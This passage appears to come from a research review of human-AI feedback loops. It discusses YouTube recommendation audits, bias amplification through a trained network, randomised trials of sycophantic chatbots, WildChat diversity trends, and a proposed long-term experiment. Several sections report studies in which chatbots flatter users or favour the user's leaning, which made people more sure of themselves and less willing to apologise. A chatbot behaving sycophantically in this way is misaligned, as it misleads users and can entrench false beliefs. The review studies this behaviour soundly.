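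YouTube's homepage somewhat resembles the site in the news model, since a longer history makes both slower to change their recommendations. The sidebar is more like a site that counts only recent clicks, so most of any lock-in there would have to come from the user. But the bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, so the experiment can't show whether a video stops affecting recommendations after a number of later videos or after a period of time.

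Another experiment compared 125 people with bots that left the choice to YouTube. Four bots watched the first 60 videos in each person's history. One then continued with the person's next 60 videos, while the other three each followed one type of recommendation, either the top one in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. On average, these three bots watched less partisan videos than the person did. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. Thirty far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation of the partisanship score. The gap hardly changed over the next 60 videos, so there was no sign of a gradual escalation.

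Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. But YouTube may have influenced those preferences before the researchers copied the history, which is the same baseline problem. The bots also ignored the content of the videos they picked. A person who always picks the most partisan video from a moderate list could still lead the system to recommend more like it. The findings also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of borderline content.

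### A bias that grows on the way through

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested both halves of the loop, but with different people at each stage. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. Fifty new participants then made 300 judgements, seeing the network's answer after each of their own. They chose "more sad" 50% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers, 51% in the first 50 of these judgements and 61% in the last 50.

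Participants gave their first answer to each set before they saw the network's answer, so they had learned the bias rather than copied it. When the researchers replaced the network with people who had seen the first group's answers, the bias didn't spread.

In this experiment, one trip around the loop increased a bias of 3 percentage points to 6 on average and 11 by the last block. Glickman and Sharot ran only one trip and never retrained the network on the new participants' answers, so they didn't test whether the bias would keep growing. If every trip multiplied it by two to four, it would grow exponentially until everyone answered "more sad" every time. The amplification also depended on how noisy the training data were. After training on correct answers with 3% of them switched to "more sad", the network had a bias of 3%. After training on random answers with the same slight tilt, it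 classified every set as more sad. People working alone tended to correct themselves. The first group's bias fell from 7 points in the first block to 2 in the rest.

The 300 trials were also too few to show where the new participants' bias would have stopped growing. If people gradually learn to match the network, their answers should level off near its own 65%.

In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. When they worked with an algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 percentage points, they came to overstate it by 5 points on average, and by about one point more with every block. An accurate algorithm made them more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally large. This supports the trust model's assumption that users underestimate the echo.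 The researchers didn't test whether these effects lasted.

### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

Randomised studies of sycophantic chatbots mostly test whether outputs change users, and their results conflict. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Those who read a sycophantic reply felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends.

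These experiments had no group without advice, so they can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people more sure of themselves or the other chatbot made them less sure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or give away. Before each decision, they stated which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

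The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no conversation did. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic version weakened this convergence, but it didn't drive people significantly further apart than no chatbot did. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

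Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this is because users expect some flattery and discount it, like Chandra and colleagues' informed user. More flattery than they are used to can still sway them. To test how the user's state affects the output, the researchers also changed only the leaning in a standard opening message. The chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when that consideration supported the stated leaning. The study therefore found both halves of the loop in the same setting, but each participant discussed a decision only once.

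The 62% figure gives a rough value for π, the share of sycophantic replies in the model of Chandra and colleagues. If impartial replies support the user half the time and sycophantic ones always do, π is about 0.24, which is above the fabricating bot's threshold of 1/6. But even at π = 0.2, only 9% of undecided, unsuspecting users in the model become 99% sure of a falsehood. A small number of people could therefore spiral without being visible in an average movement towards agreement.

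Results in other studies also depend on the comparison. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and only versions made explicitly more or less sycophantic sometimes did. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule and found that a default chatbot raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the rule. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs than a more sycophantic one did.

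One plausible reason for the conflict is that a chatbot can provide useful facts about investing but gets only one side of a quarrel. The evidence for this is weak, though, because Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between objective and subjective decisions.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has the longest exposure. It assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations over three weeks, and about 84% of them completed all 12. The researchers measured participants' preference for AI over human advice every week, so they could track changes. But participants picked their topics from 16 prompts, and the study doesn't follow one belief through repeated conversations about it.

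### Are users' messages becoming less varied?

Qiu and colleagues looked for the whole loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They reasoned that if models and people learn from each other, what users write should become less varied, especially after the release of a version trained on newer human data. To measure variety, they extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. The variety score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

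Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The variety of all concepts together fell with both models. The evidence about new versions is more consistent. At all three version changes with enough data, the trend in the main measure bent downwards. The trend in one alternative measure bent upwards at one change, but not significantly. Among the most active 1% of users, after controlling for the individual user and other factors, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two fell significantly.

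A sudden bend rules out causes that change smoothly, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of users. But a new version differs from the old one in more than its training data. If it is better at some tasks or refuses more requests, people may change what they ask for, and the trend would bend without any feedback through training. People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference in moral and political concepts. They say they don't know why variety falls at these dates, and call for randomised trials.

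The data are also a poor match for a model of one user. The average person in the dataset had only five conversations, and what people ask a chatbot about isn't necessarily what they believe. A group's messages can become less varied because its members grow more alike, even if each member covers as many topics as before.

### Which parameters have numbers?

The next table sets the measurements beside the parameters of the models.

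| Parameter | Closest measurement | Length of exposure | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from each output | Liu and colleagues: slanted lists mostly had no detectable effect | Up to 5 videos | Small pushes over hundreds of videos |
| How the push changes as the user drifts | Glickman and Sharot: bias rose from block to block | 300 judgements | Whether it levels off |
| Pull of the anchor, or fading | None | – | How much drift remains after exposure ends |
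| System's memory of the user | Hosseinmardi and colleagues: about 30 videos for the sidebar, longer for the homepage | 90 to 120 videos after the switch | Response to people whose tastes really change |
| Rate of sycophancy (π) | Conlon and Schwardmann: about 0.24 | One three-minute conversation | Whether it rises as the user grows surer |
| User's trust in the adviser | Glickman and Sharot: people switched to the network's answer in 33% of disagreements | 300 judgements | Trust in an adviser that repeats the user's own view |
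| Adviser's learning from users | Glickman and Sharot: a bias of 3 points became 15 | One round of training | Effect of repeated retraining |

The best measurements are of single steps in the loop. There is little or no data on the anchor's pull or on how the push changes with distance, the parameters that determine whether drift has a limit.

### An experiment to find the limit

Running the existing experiments for a few more sessions wouldn't settle whether the loop exists. Suppose each session with a system pushes a user by 0.01 standard deviations, and feedback per session is slightly negative, zero or slightly positive. The one-line model then gives the following drift, in standard deviations.

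| Feedback per session | After 12 sessions | After 100 sessions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | None |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 3.12 | None |

After 12 sessions, the number in the three-week chatbot study, the three cases are practically the same. After 100 they are far apart, but a curve could also flatten because participants got tired or the news changed.

A staggered start would deal with this. One group would use the adaptive system for 100 sessions while another got random content, and then both would use the adaptive system for 20 more. If feedback is −0.02, the experienced users would move another 0.02 standard deviations over those 20 sessions, and the newcomers 0.17. If feedback is zero, both would move 0.20. If it is positive, the experienced users would move much further than the newcomers. About 750 people per group would be enough to tell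 feedback of −0.02 from zero feedback, if individual changes over the 20 sessions have a standard deviation of 1.

Three further groups would show where a limit comes from:

- One would switch from the adaptive system to random content after 100 sessions. If the effects fade by 2% per session, half of the drift would be gone after about 34 sessions. If instead each output has less effect than the last, most of it would remain.
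- One would get recommendations based on a profile that the system fixed on the first day. If these users drift as far as those whose system keeps learning, closing the loop adds nothing.
- One would get random content throughout, as the baseline.

All groups would rate a few items from the same fixed set at regular intervals. Music or film genres would be safer subjects than politics. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a browser extension to alter chatbot replies, so that researchers outside the AI companies could run such trials.

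The measure also matters, because an attitude index that stops at 1 would make any drift appear to have a limit. Researchers could instead measure how much opposing content it takes to bring people back to where they started. Even so, no trial could detect every kind of unlimited drift. In the one-item version of Kalimeris and colleagues' model, drift grows so slowly that it would appear to have a limit in any experiment of realistic length.
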